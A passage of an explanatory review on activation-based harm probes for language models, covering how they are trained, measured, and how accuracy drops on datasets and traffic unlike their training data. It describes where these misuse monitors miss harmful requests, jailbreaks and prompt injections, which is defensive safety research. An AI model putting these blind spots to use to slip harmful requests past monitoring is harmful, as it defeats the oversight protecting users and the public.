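# Do harm probes trained on curated examples work on real user traffic?

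## Harm probes and how live traffic differs from their training data

A harm probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activity to estimate how likely a request or exchange is to be harmful. Developers use such probes to catch misuse, such as attempts to get working malware or help with a chemical weapon from a chatbot. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their findings shaped the probes Google DeepMind now runs on public versions of Gemini, Google's language model, to detect requests for help with cyber-attacks.

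A probe learns from labelled examples, most of which come from curated training sets. Researchers write, generate or select the examples in these sets, including synthetic prompts and red-team prompts (which testers write to provoke a model into misbehaving). The probe then has to judge live traffic, which is the requests and conversations that real users send to a deployed model. A distribution shift is any systematic difference between the training data and the data a probe must judge.

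### What a probe computes

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, write the update for token $t$ at layer $l$ as

$$h_t^l = h_t^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^l(x_t) + \mathrm{MLP}^l(x_t)$$

The attention term brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP term, a small neural network, transforms the result. The vector $h_t^l$ is an activation, the set of numbers the model computes for one token at one layer. Because attention draws on all earlier tokens, the activation at the last token of a request contains information about the whole request.

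The simplest probe is linear. It takes an activation $x$ and computes

$$\text{score} = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $w$ holds one weight for each number in $x$. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products and adds a constant $b$. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ then maps the sum to the range from 0 to 1. Geometrically, $w$ is a direction in the space of activations, and the score depends only on how far $x$ lies along it. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced these probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* to study what the intermediate layers of a network contain, and harm detection came later.

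Training sets the values of $w$ and $b$. Each example has a label $y$, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, and an optimiser adjusts the weights to lower the cross-entropy loss over all examples:

$$-\left[\,y \log(\text{score}) + (1-y)\log(1-\text{score})\,\right]$$

A harmful example with a score of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, and one with a score of 0.1 adds about 2.3, so confident mistakes raise the loss most. Training the probe does not change the language model. The formula does not refer to harm, so any direction that separates the examples labeled harmful from those labeled harmless lowers the loss, even if it tracks some other difference between them.

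Designers still have to choose which activations to use. Wang and colleagues used the last token's activations at the last layer, while Kramár and colleagues used a middle layer and combined all the tokens' scores into one, which is called pooling.

Probes are attractive because they add little computation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie et al., 2025) points out that obtaining the activations takes no extra computation, since the model already produces them in order to answer. The probe then needs roughly one multiplication per entry of the activation vector. For a model with 8 billion parameters and activations of 4,096 numbers, that is about two million times less arithmetic per token than the model itself performs, whereas using a second language model of similar size as a monitor could double the total computation.

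### Measuring a probe on ten inputs

A developer acts on a score by picking a threshold and flagging every input that scores above it. The ten invented inputs below show how the usual measures work.

| Input | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Harmful? | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | no | no |

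With the threshold at 0.5, the probe flags only input A.

- *Recall* is the share of harmful inputs that the probe flags: one of four, or 25%.
- The *miss rate* is the share that it does not flag: three of four, or 75%.
- The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless inputs that it flags: none of six, or 0%.
- The *base rate* is the share of all inputs that are truly harmful: four of ten, or 40%.
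- *AUC* is the probability that a random harmful input scores higher than a random harmless one. The table contains 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs, and only one is in the wrong order (E scores below D), so the AUC is 23/24, or 0.96. Guessing gives 0.5.

This probe ranks harmful inputs above harmless ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.96, but it misses three out of four harmful inputs because its threshold is too high. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 raises recall to 75% with no false positives. Lowering it to 0.25 catches every harmful input but also flags one in six harmless inputs.

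The error can also run the other way. Adding 0.3 to every score in the table leaves the order and the AUC unchanged, but at a threshold of 0.5 the probe now catches all four harmful inputs and flags two of the six harmless ones. Developers normally set the threshold using data they already have. If unfamiliar inputs then push all scores up or down together, the probe's errors at that threshold can change while its AUC stays the same. AUC alone therefore doesn't show whether the probe would work at the threshold its developer chose.

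### Three kinds of shift

Suppose a probe is trained on one-line English requests, and a user then asks in Russian for a phishing email, below four pages of pasted correspondence. A reviewer would give this request the same label as a one-line English version. But the change in language and the added text alter the model's activations, which may now lie in a region where the training examples did not constrain the probe's score.

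The meaning of "harmful" can change while the inputs stay the same, because a company rewrites its policy or someone else does the labelling. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) ran two automatic moderation tools on the same user turns in *WildChat*, a log of about a million conversations with OpenAI's chatbots. Detoxify, an open-source classifier, flagged 8.12% of the turns and OpenAI's Moderation API flagged 6.05%, but only 3.73% were flagged by both, little more than a third of the turns that either tool flagged. When the researchers checked the disputed cases by hand, most were toxic, so each tool was missing toxic turns that the other caught. A probe that reproduced Detoxify's labels perfectly would still score badly against OpenAI's.

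The base rate of harmful requests can also change while the inputs in each class and their labels stay the same. This changes the share of flags that are correct, but not the probe's recall, false positive rate or AUC. At the table's threshold of 0.25, the probe has full recall and a false positive rate of one in six. If 40% of requests are harmful, four of every five flags are correct. If one request in a thousand is harmful, the probe flags all 100 harmful requests out of 100,000 along with 16,650 harmless ones, so about 0.6% of its flags are correct.

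Base rates differ a good deal even within one service. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) presents a million conversations with 25 models from a single website, with the output of OpenAI's moderation tool for each message. Based on the paper's counts, about 23% of conversations with the open model Vicuna-33B contained a flagged user message, compared with 2.3% of those with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo.

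Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold by minimising a weighted average of error rates. False positives on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false positives on hard negatives 2. (A hard negative is a harmless example that closely resembles a harmful one, such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked.) They chose these weights because real attacks are rare.

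The three shifts tend to occur together, and a fall in accuracy does not show which one caused it. Distinguishing them is useful because they have different remedies. Unfamiliar inputs need broader training data, a new definition of harm needs new labels, and a new base rate may need only a different threshold.

### Curated sets

AdvBench, from 2023, is among the most common sources of harmful examples. *Beware of Your Po!* (2025) describes it as 520 harmful behaviours written as instructions. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced *HarmBench* as a standard benchmark for attacks on language models. They had GPT-4 condense the usage policies of four AI companies into one summary, then wrote 510 behaviours that break such rules. Of the 400 that are text only, 200 are modelled on AdvBench and similar sets, 100 ask for copyrighted material, and 100 come with a passage of context, such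 as a profile of the person the requested message should persuade.

Mazeika and colleagues made several passes over HarmBench to remove or alter "dual-intent" requests, which people might make for good or bad reasons. Their example is a request for instructions on inserting custom DNA into a virus, which plausibly comes from far more students and researchers than attackers. Removing such requests makes sense for a benchmark of refusals, because the right answer to them is unclear. But it leaves a probe trained on HarmBench with few examples of the requests that are hardest to classify in real traffic.

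The harmless half of a training set often comes from Alpaca, a collection of about 52,000 instructions that a language model generated. Researchers typically combine one harmful set with one harmless set and cap large sets so that about half of the training examples are harmful. Wang and colleagues follow earlier work in doing this, with a cap of 500 examples.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) points to a weakness in this design. AdvBench and HarmBench contain only malicious prompts, which makes it trivial to learn shortcuts, features that predict the label in the training data but aren't what makes a request harmful. If every harmful example comes from one collection and every harmless example from another, anything that distinguishes the collections also predicts the label. Prompt length can be one such feature. HarmBench prompts average about 18 tokens, with a range of 6 to 39, by the count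 in *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026), which evidently leaves out the context passages. Alpaca's prompts are similar, averaging about 20 tokens. If the harmless examples come from Dolly instead, a set of expert-written prompts that average 110 tokens, length alone carries information about the label.

Using production data can reduce the mismatch between training data and live traffic without eliminating it. Kramár and colleagues trained on samples of real traffic from one Google product, with personal details removed, but used them only as harmless examples. Their attack examples came from cybersecurity experts and synthetic generation.

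### Logs of real use

Researchers usually use two public logs in place of live traffic. Zhao and colleagues collected WildChat between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to anyone who agreed to share their conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains conversations from April to August 2023 on the Vicuna model's demo and Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare models.

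| | HarmBench (text) | Alpaca | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the prompts | researchers | a language model | visitors to a model-testing site | users of a free chatbot |
| Size | 400 | 52,002 | 1,000,000 | 1,039,785 |
| Mean tokens per user prompt | 18 | 20 | 70 | 296 |
| Mean turns | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Languages | 1 | 1 | 65 | 68 |
| Turns in English | all | all | 78% | 53% |
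| Harmful or flagged user turns | 100% by design | 0.01% | 3.1% | 6.1% |

Except in the HarmBench column, the figures come from Zhao and colleagues and the flags from OpenAI's moderation tool. The 3.1% for LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a sample of only 1,000 examples. Across the full log, Zheng and colleagues found that the tool flagged something in about 5% of conversations, and they suspected it was missing more.

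Prompt length in WildChat varies widely. Its standard deviation is 1,609 tokens, more than five times the mean, which implies a small number of very long inputs, such as pasted documents or code. About 41% of WildChat conversations have more than one turn, and 3.7% have more than ten. After English, the most common languages are Chinese (13% of turns) and Russian (12%). Harmful traffic is also more repetitive than curated sets. Zhao and colleagues counted 3,903 uses of a single jailbreak (a prompt meant to get around a model's refusals) by 211 users, and many of the jailbreaks in the log are exact copies of texts that circulate online.

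The kinds of harm also differ. Sexual content accounts for 88.5% of the flagged user turns in WildChat, so only about 0.7% of all user turns are flagged for anything else. None of HarmBench's seven categories is named for sexual content, and they include cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, copyright and misinformation. Requests about weapons or hacking are therefore likely to be far rarer in live traffic than the 6% base rate in the table. OpenAI's tool can't measure how rare, because its categories in these logs are sexual content, harassment, violence, hate and self-harm.

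Neither log is a fair sample of what a commercial product receives. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the LMSYS conversations as evaluation sessions in which people probe and compare models, with adversarial and explicit prompts concentrated near the start. Zheng and colleagues themselves found clusters of near-identical prompts that scripts may have submitted in bulk. A later edition of WildChat runs to July 2025, but its daily volume spikes hugely late in the period, and *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses only conversations from before September 2024 to avoid most of this non-conversational activity. The two logs also differ from each other. *WildVis* (2024) reports a cluster of prompts for the image generator Midjourney in WildChat and one of chemistry questions in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Either log is a harder test for a probe than a curated set,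 but good results on one do not establish how accurate the probe would be on another company's users.

### ToxicChat, an early result for text classifiers

Researchers ran into the gap between curated data and real prompts before harm probes were in common use. For *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected 10,166 user prompts from the Vicuna demo over two weeks in the spring of 2023. An automatic filter set aside prompts that were very unlikely to be toxic, four researchers labeled the rest, and 7.1% of the total were toxic. OpenAI's moderation tool caught 11.7% of the toxic prompts, and Perspective API, a widely used toxicity scorer, caught 2.7%. Most of the prompts these two tools flagged were toxic. HateBERT, a model for detecting abusive language, caught 77% of the toxic prompts, but about 94% of its flags were wrong.

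Lin and colleagues then ran a cleaner test by keeping the classifier the same and varying its training data. When they trained RoBERTa, a small text model, on six older toxicity datasets together, its recall on ToxicChat was 37% and its precision (the share of flags that are correct) was 50%. When they trained it on the training half of ToxicChat, recall was 69% and precision was 76%. Recall on jailbreaks was 5% with the older datasets and 84% with ToxicChat.

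These numbers are out of date, and OpenAI had already released a newer moderation model by August 2023. The older datasets came largely from social media, where people state opinions rather than give instructions, and the prompts were more than 99% English. All of the systems were text classifiers with no access to the activations of the model users were talking to.

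## Accuracy on datasets left out of training

ToxicChat trained a classifier on older datasets and tested it on prompts from a different source. Others have since done the same with harm probes, mostly using public datasets left out of training. This is harder than the usual test, in which a developer scores the probe on a random share of each training dataset that was set aside. Prompts from one dataset tend to share authors, subjects and formatting, so a probe can do well on the set-aside share by relying on shortcuts. A dataset from another source changes all of these at once. But it is still curated, so these tests measure how much accuracy drops when the source changes, not how much it drops when the probe moves to live traffic.

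### Probes trained on one pair of datasets

Wang and colleagues combined Alpaca's harmless instructions with one of two harmful sets, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. They trained a support vector machine, a standard method that places the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples of each. They repeated this for seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. On set-aside prompts from the training datasets, accuracy was between 98.8% and 100%. They then tested each probe on HarmBench, AdvBench and Dolly, none of which it had seen. Six of their fourteen probes did as follows (accuracy in %):

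| Model | Harmful training set | Set-aside prompts | HarmBench (all harmful) | AdvBench (all harmful) | Dolly (all harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 100.0 | 16.5 | 21.7 | 79.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 89.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5 | 29.0 | 41.7 | 86.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 7.5 | 15.2 | 94.2 |
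| Qwen2.5-14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 30.5 | 43.4 | 84.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 89.0 |

Every prompt in HarmBench and AdvBench is harmful, so accuracy on these sets is recall at the threshold fixed in training. A probe that flags nothing scores 0% on an all-harmful set and 100% on an all-harmless one, so a score of 0% does not mean that the probe has the two classes backwards. Dolly's prompts are all harmless, so accuracy there is 100% minus the false positive rate. The Gemma-3-27B probe trained on BeaverTailsEval scored about 80% on Dolly, which means it flagged about a fifth of ordinary requests.

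The Dolly column shows that nine of the fourteen probes flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless prompts than of HarmBench's harmful ones. At those thresholds, flagging the same overall share of prompts at random would have caught more of HarmBench. This suggests that the low recall is due to poor ranking, not just a threshold that is too high. In the ten-input example, the ranking was almost perfect and only the threshold was too high.

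Results depended heavily on the harmful training set. In all seven models, training on BeaverTailsEval gave higher recall on both attack sets than training on ForbiddenQuestions, by up to 41 percentage points, but also more false positives on Dolly. Larger models did not consistently do better. Llama-3.1-70B's probes caught less of HarmBench than the 8B model's did. Wang and colleagues also tested probes on the first and middle layers of three models, with BeaverTailsEval as the harmful training set, and the best recall on AdvBench was 46%. Models without instruction training gave similar results. The same three models labelled at least 96.5% of HarmBench correctly when asked directly, so the prompts were not obscure.

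### Leaving out each dataset in turn

A single training pair may simply be a bad one. A leave-one-dataset-out test reduces that risk by using many datasets and giving each a turn as the unseen one. For a collection $\mathcal{D}$ of datasets, the result for dataset $D_i$ is

$$\text{LODO}_i = \text{Metric}\left(f_{\mathcal{D}\setminus D_i},\; D_i\right)$$

where $f_{\mathcal{D}\setminus D_i}$ is a probe trained on every dataset except $D_i$. Seventeen datasets need seventeen probes, which is cheap because a linear probe trains in minutes once the activations are stored.

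For *When Benchmarks Lie*, Max Fomin of the security vendor Zenity ran this test on 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. A vendor has some interest in showing that standard tests fall short, though the probes that lose accuracy here are his own. He merged one very small dataset into a similar one, which left 17 rounds. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts, five contain only harmless ones, and six contain both.

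The collection's "malicious" prompts include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password from a model, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in an email or a tool's output to take over a model working for someone else. Only AdvBench and HarmBench consist of plain harmful requests. They supply 920 prompts, less than 1% of the total, so the overall averages are weak evidence of accuracy on such requests.

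The main probe is logistic regression, the linear formula with a sigmoid, applied to the activation at the last token of the user's message. Fomin tested it in two ways. In five-fold cross-validation, each probe trains on four fifths of the mixed data and is tested on the remaining fifth, so every dataset appears in both the training and test data. The second method leaves whole datasets out of training and tests the probe on those.

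| Model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, whole datasets left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The fall in AUC from 0.996 to 0.912 means that the probe puts 88 in every 1,000 harmful-harmless pairs in the wrong order, up from 4. A partial run on Llama-3.3-70B, which is almost nine times as large as the 8B model, did no better, with an AUC of 0.910. On the official test splits that six of the datasets provide, the AUC was 0.997, so testing on those splits did not reveal the fall.

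These AUCs pool the scores from all the rounds, so they compare scores from 17 different probes. A probe whose scores all run high or low can lower the pooled AUC even if it ranks the examples in its left-out dataset well.

### The spread between datasets

Accuracy varies widely around the average. For Llama-3.1-8B, Fomin gives accuracy on each left-out dataset, at a threshold of 0.5, for three kinds of classifier. The first uses the raw activations. The second uses features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, in the hope that each number stands for one recognisable concept. For this model the list has 131,072 entries, of which about 47 are nonzero at any token. The third is a small neural network with one hidden layer of 512 units.

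| Left-out dataset | Contents | Activations (%) | Autoencoder features (%) | Neural network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | harmful requests | 90.8 | 92.9 | 97.1 |
| HarmBench | harmful requests | 42.8 | 36.2 | 44.8 |
| WildJailbreak | jailbreaks, 91% malicious | 78.6 | 80.7 | 79.6 |
| InjecAgent | injections in tool outputs | 98.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| BIPIA | injections in emails, code and tables, 95% malicious | 63.1 | 26.1 | 60.1 |
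| Dolly | harmless instructions | 99.6 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| Enron | harmless business emails | 82.6 | 85.7 | 81.1 |
| All 17, weighted by size | | 81.8 | 74.5 | 80.1 |
| Pooled AUC | | 0.912 | 0.838 | 0.841 |

The plain linear probe did best overall on this model. Most of the autoencoder's shortfall in average accuracy comes from BIPIA, the largest dataset. On Gemma-3-27B, autoencoder features did better than activations, with 76.2% accuracy compared with 68.3%. Accuracy depended more on which dataset was left out than on which classifier was used. HarmBench had the lowest accuracy for both the plain probe and the neural network, and the second lowest for the autoencoder features, after BIPIA.

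HarmBench's composition may partly explain this. Half of its text prompts are copyright requests or prompts with added context, and little else in the collection resembles them. This is a guess, because Fomin does not break the misses down by type.

Enron is probably the dataset closest to what users paste into a chatbot at work. The probe flagged 17.4% of these ordinary emails when Enron was left out of training, and 0.8% when the training data included other Enron emails. A developer who had seen only the second figure would have underestimated the false alarm rate by a factor of about 20.

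A good result on one model also does not carry over to another. The Llama-3.1-8B probe caught 98.9% of InjecAgent, while the Qwen-3.5-2B probe caught none of it. On Llama-3.3-70B, recall on the same dataset was 29% at one layer and 65% at another. Small design choices can also raise recall on one dataset and lower it on another. When Fomin took the activation from the last token of the formatted input, a few tokens after the end of the user's message, recall on HarmBench rose from 43% to 65%, but recall on LLMail, a set of injections in emails, fell from 71% to 29%. A developer cannot pick the better token without labelled examples of the traffic the probe will be used on.

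A poorly chosen threshold reduces accuracy further, and AUC does not measure this loss. Gemma-3-27B's probe had the highest AUC of the four models, 0.920, but at a threshold of 0.5 it classified only 68.3% of prompts correctly, compared with 81.8% for Llama-3.1-8B's. A different threshold would probably have closed much of that gap, but the best threshold varied widely across the left-out datasets.

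Some details of the test inflate the probes' measured accuracy. About 10.5% of the prompts, all of them harmless, have an exact duplicate in another dataset, so a left-out harmless dataset could include prompts the probe had seen in training. For three of the four models, Fomin also chose the layer and token by their accuracy on the left-out datasets, which a developer facing new traffic cannot do. He tried seven standard remedies for the gap between training and left-out datasets, and none changed average accuracy by as much as two points.

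*Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) repeated the test on 13 benchmarks and three models, but ranked each dataset's malicious prompts against one shared pool of harmless ones. Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of about 0.81 on HarmBench, while Qwen3.5-9B's AUC was close to 1 on most datasets. Appending a short instruction to classify the message, and reading the activation after that instruction, raised Llama's HarmBench AUC to 0.91.

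### Why the two studies look so different

Wang and colleagues report recall close to zero, while Fomin reports an AUC above 0.9. The results differ partly because recall, unlike AUC, depends on the threshold. The two studies are comparable because both tested Llama-3.1-8B at its last layer on the same three datasets.

| Training data | AdvBench recall | HarmBench recall | Dolly false positives |
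|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: Alpaca and ForbiddenQuestions | 15.2% | 7.5% | 5.8% |
| Wang and colleagues: Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval | 41.7% | 29.0% | 14.0% |
| Fomin: the 16 other datasets | 90.8% | 42.8% | 0.4% |

On a common measure the gap on HarmBench is much smaller, and most of what remains is on AdvBench and Dolly. The training data differ in both size and variety. Wang and colleagues' probes saw at most 1,000 prompts from two sources, and Fomin's saw roughly 100,000 from sixteen. (The match is not exact, because the type of classifier and the sample of prompts also differ.)

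Another of Fomin's experiments suggests that the improvement on AdvBench did not come from variety itself. He left out whole categories instead of single datasets, so AdvBench and HarmBench were both missing from training. Recall on the two sets together fell from 71% to 45%, close to the best of Wang and colleagues' results, even though this probe still trained on tens of thousands of jailbreaks, injections and harmless prompts. Accuracy on the other categories changed by less than four points.

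The 90.8% on AdvBench seems to depend on having HarmBench in the training data. The two sets lie close together in activation space, as expected, since HarmBench is partly modelled on AdvBench. Leaving out only one of them is therefore an easy test. Taken together, both studies suggest that a probe misses more than half of plain harmful requests at its default threshold when its training data contain nothing written in a similar style. This evidence is narrow because it comes from two related English test sets.

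A lack of variety in the harmless training data explains the false positives on Dolly. Fomin's training data contained four other harmless sources, including the instruction dataset OpenOrca. Wang and colleagues had only Alpaca, so their probes were not trained on harmless text that looked different from it. Harmless prompts are easy to collect in bulk, which makes false positives easier to reduce than the loss of recall.

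### Near-perfect transfer at Google DeepMind

Some probes did work on new datasets. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published informal research notes that included a test of harmful-intent probes on Gemma 2 9B. They expected probes built on sparse autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar prompts than ordinary linear probes.

The training data came from HarmBench and Alpaca. The team looked for formatting differences between the two sources and removed them. For example, only Alpaca contained questions, so question marks set it apart from HarmBench, whose prompts were all instructions. The team also edited the prompts so that surface wording would no longer reveal the label. They added jailbreaks to some harmful requests and made others harmless by wrapping the same text in an innocent task, such as counting its words, or by telling the model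 to ignore it.

The 3,850 test examples came from other sources: AdvBench, an internal set of chat data, and a benchmark of harmless prompts that models often refuse because they sound toxic. The team also used jailbreaks and innocent tasks that did not appear in training, such as returning the text in capital letters. The linear probe's AUC was 1.0 on its training and validation data and 0.999 on this new set.

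Probes on autoencoder features did worse. A probe limited to a single feature could not fit even the training data. A probe with around 20 features fitted the training data and did well on the validation set, but its performance dropped more than the linear probe's on the new prompts. The team also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of each activation. Compared with a probe trained on the original activations, it scored at most 0.0024 lower on familiar data and 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar data.

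An AUC of 0.999 shows that a linear probe can separate harmful from harmless intent on prompts that differ from its training data, including hard negatives that share their wording with harmful requests. This is also evidence against the idea that such failures are unavoidable. It is unclear how large the change in prompts was, because AdvBench again stands in for unseen harmful requests after training on HarmBench, and that pairing already gave Fomin's probe 91% recall. The team say that if they had not cleaned the data first, the linear probes would presumably have learned the formatting differences too and generalised less well. The notes give only AUCs, which don't show how many harmful prompts the probe would catch at a threshold chosen on the training data.

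### From synthetic conversations to more realistic ones

McKenzie and colleagues tested a larger change in data in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. Their probes aim to detect conversations in which the model's output could have serious real-world consequences. This category overlaps with harm but is not the same, since it includes both a request for help with money laundering and a patient's question about a drug dose.

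They trained on about 8,000 messages from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. GPT-4o first invented pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, and then wrote a message that someone in each situation might send, in a range of tones, lengths, styles and four languages. The researchers dropped examples in which particular words gave the label away. Six outside datasets served as the test:

- conversations from Anthropic's HH-RLHF collection
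- medical transcripts
- dialogues between doctors and patients
- posts about mental health
- red-team prompts in several languages
- synthetic exchanges in which a model uses tools

An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token's score, performed best on the development data. Attention probes had a mean AUC across the six test sets of 0.916 on Llama-3.3-70B, 0.913 on Gemma-3-27B and 0.887 on Llama-3.1-8B. A probe on the last token alone, the position that Wang and colleagues used, did consistently worse. A classifier trained on the same synthetic messages but using only word frequencies did much worse, so the attention probe had learned more than vocabulary.

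This is the best evidence here that synthetic training data can work on text from other sources, because the test sets differ from the training data in author, format and subject. Several choices made the test easier than live traffic would be. GPT-4o both wrote the training set and labelled the test sets, so the probe only had to reproduce one model's labelling of high stakes, although the researchers' own labels on a sample largely agreed with it. The researchers discarded every example that GPT-4o rated in the middle of its ten-point scale or could not rate confidently, and a probe would be most likely to err on these examples. They also used parts of four test datasets during development, so only the mental health posts and the red-team prompts were fully unseen.

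Compared with the language-model classifiers in the same study, the probe did well on the red-team prompts and poorly on the mental health posts, for reasons the researchers could not identify. Its scores also generally underestimated the stakes relative to GPT-4o's labels, so a threshold carried over from the training data would miss more high-stakes cases than expected.

McKenzie and colleagues describe their mean AUC of 0.916 as robust generalisation, while Fomin presents an almost identical 0.912 as a warning. The figures are not strictly comparable, since the first averages six AUCs and the second pools 17 rounds. How useful such a probe is in practice depends on how many false alarms a developer can accept. When McKenzie and colleagues allowed false positives on 1% of low-stakes conversations, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones. They concluded that it could not work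 alone where a false positive directly affects a user, but could serve as a first filter that passes suspicious cases to a check that uses more compute.

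## Experiments on what harm probes have learned

Tests on left-out datasets measure how far accuracy falls but do not explain why. Wang and colleagues propose that their probes learned surface features of the harmful datasets, namely their style of instruction and trigger words such as "bomb", rather than harmfulness itself. They argue for this with three studies, one comparing the probes with word counts and two using prompts that separate alarming wording from actual harm.

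### Word counts on familiar data

Wang and colleagues first replaced the probe with a naive Bayes classifier, which uses only the text of a prompt. During training it counts how often each word, or each run of two or three words, occurs in the harmful and in the harmless prompts. It then gives a new prompt the score

$$\log\frac{P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{harmless})} + \sum_{w}\log\frac{P(w \mid \text{harmful})}{P(w \mid \text{harmless})}$$

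where the sum runs over the words $w$ in the prompt, and flags the prompt if the score is above zero. Suppose "hack" makes up one word in 200 in the harmful prompts and one in 20,000 in the harmless ones. Each occurrence then adds log 100, or about 4.6, to the score.

On the datasets where the probes were over 98% accurate, naive Bayes was 84% to 100% accurate, and mostly above 95%. Vocabulary alone is therefore nearly enough to tell these datasets apart, so a probe's high accuracy on them is no evidence that it detects anything more. But this does not show that the probes rely on vocabulary, because two classifiers can reach the same answers in different ways. The comparison also covers only familiar data, and McKenzie and colleagues' probe clearly outperformed a word-frequency classifier on text from other sources.

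### Harmless rewrites of harmful prompts

A more direct test is to change a prompt's meaning while keeping its form. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to replace the dangerous words in four harmful datasets with innocent ones, keeping the grammar and length the same. They trained probes on each original dataset paired with Alpaca or Dolly, then tested them on the cleaned prompts, which should be classified as harmless. (One table caption in the paper implies the opposite scoring, but the discussion of the results only makes sense if "harmless" is the correct answer.) Across three models, the probes classified only 8% to 37% of the cleaned prompts correctly and flagged the rest as harmful.

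The researchers then had GPT-4o paraphrase the cleaned versions of AdvBench and HarmBench, keeping the innocent meaning but changing the sentence structure. Accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. Finally, they tested probes on the harmless half of XSTest, which contains safe questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of them.

The table shows one prompt in each of these versions. The bomb and bread prompts are from Wang and colleagues, and the two paraphrases were invented for this table.

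| Version | Example | Right answer | Probes' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | How to make a bomb | harmful | 99–100% |
| Cleaned | How to make a bread | harmless | 8–37% |
| Cleaned and paraphrased | I'd like to bake a loaf. What are the steps? | harmless | 83–100% |
| Original, paraphrased | I'd like to build a bomb. What are the steps? | harmful | not tested |
| XSTest question | How to kill a Python process | harmless | 20–60% |

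The type of classifier made little difference. On Gemma-3-4B, logistic regression and a small neural network did about as badly on cleaned prompts as the support vector machine, with 23% to 30% accuracy. The neural network did somewhat better on the paraphrases (90% compared with 83%).

Some details of the rewriting probably made the probes look worse than they are. Wang and colleagues told GPT-4o to choose replacements that sound or look like the original words, such as changing "launder money" to "lauder clothes". Some cleaned prompts may therefore be odd enough to confuse the language model as well as the probe. They did not check whether the models recognised the cleaned prompts as harmless when asked directly.

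Many of the cleaned prompts were probably also near-copies of training examples. AdvBench's test split has only about 100 prompts, too few to produce a figure like 24.4%, so the researchers seem to have cleaned the whole dataset, including the four fifths they trained on. If so, most of the test prompts differed by a word or two from prompts labelled harmful in training.

The table has no row for paraphrased harmful prompts, which matters most for interpreting the paraphrase result. A probe that labeled every unfamiliar prompt harmless would score 100% on harmless paraphrases. Wang and colleagues' probes lean that way, since they missed most harmful prompts from new datasets. Missing paraphrased harmful prompts too would show that they depend heavily on phrasing, while catching them would show that they also respond to meaning.

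### What the training data select

None of these probes was trained on both harmful and harmless prompts with the same phrasing, which limits what we can conclude from their failures. In an invented example, each activation consists of two numbers. The first measures style and is 2 for phrasing typical of attack datasets and 0 for anything else. The second measures harm and is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. Every harmful training prompt is then (2, 1), and every harmless one is (0, 0).

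A support vector machine places its boundary halfway between the two groups, at right angles to the line joining them. That gives the rule

$$\text{flag if } \; 2 \times \text{style} + 1 \times \text{harm} > 2.5$$

| Prompt | Style, harm | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original harmful | 2, 1 | 5 | flagged |
| Cleaned | 2, 0 | 4 | flagged wrongly |
| Cleaned and paraphrased | 0, 0 | 0 | not flagged |
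| Harmful, paraphrased | 0, 1 | 1 | missed |

This probe reproduces Wang and colleagues' results on cleaned and paraphrased prompts, even though its input contains a perfect measure of harm. Style gets twice the weight of harm because the two training groups differ more in style than in harm. If the developer adds cleaned prompts to the training data and labels them harmless, style no longer separates the classes. The boundary then moves to harm = 0.5, and the probe classifies all four prompts in the table correctly.

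The experiments are therefore good evidence about what probes learn from this kind of training, but only weak evidence about what information the activations contain. Smith and colleagues' near-perfect probe is consistent with this, since its training data included harmful and harmless prompts that shared wording.

Wang and colleagues also plotted the activations using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. Harmful and cleaned prompts fell in the same region of the plot. But the method ignores labels, so if harm accounts for little of the total variation, the plot may not show it, even when a linear probe could find it.

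### Training on pairs with matched wording

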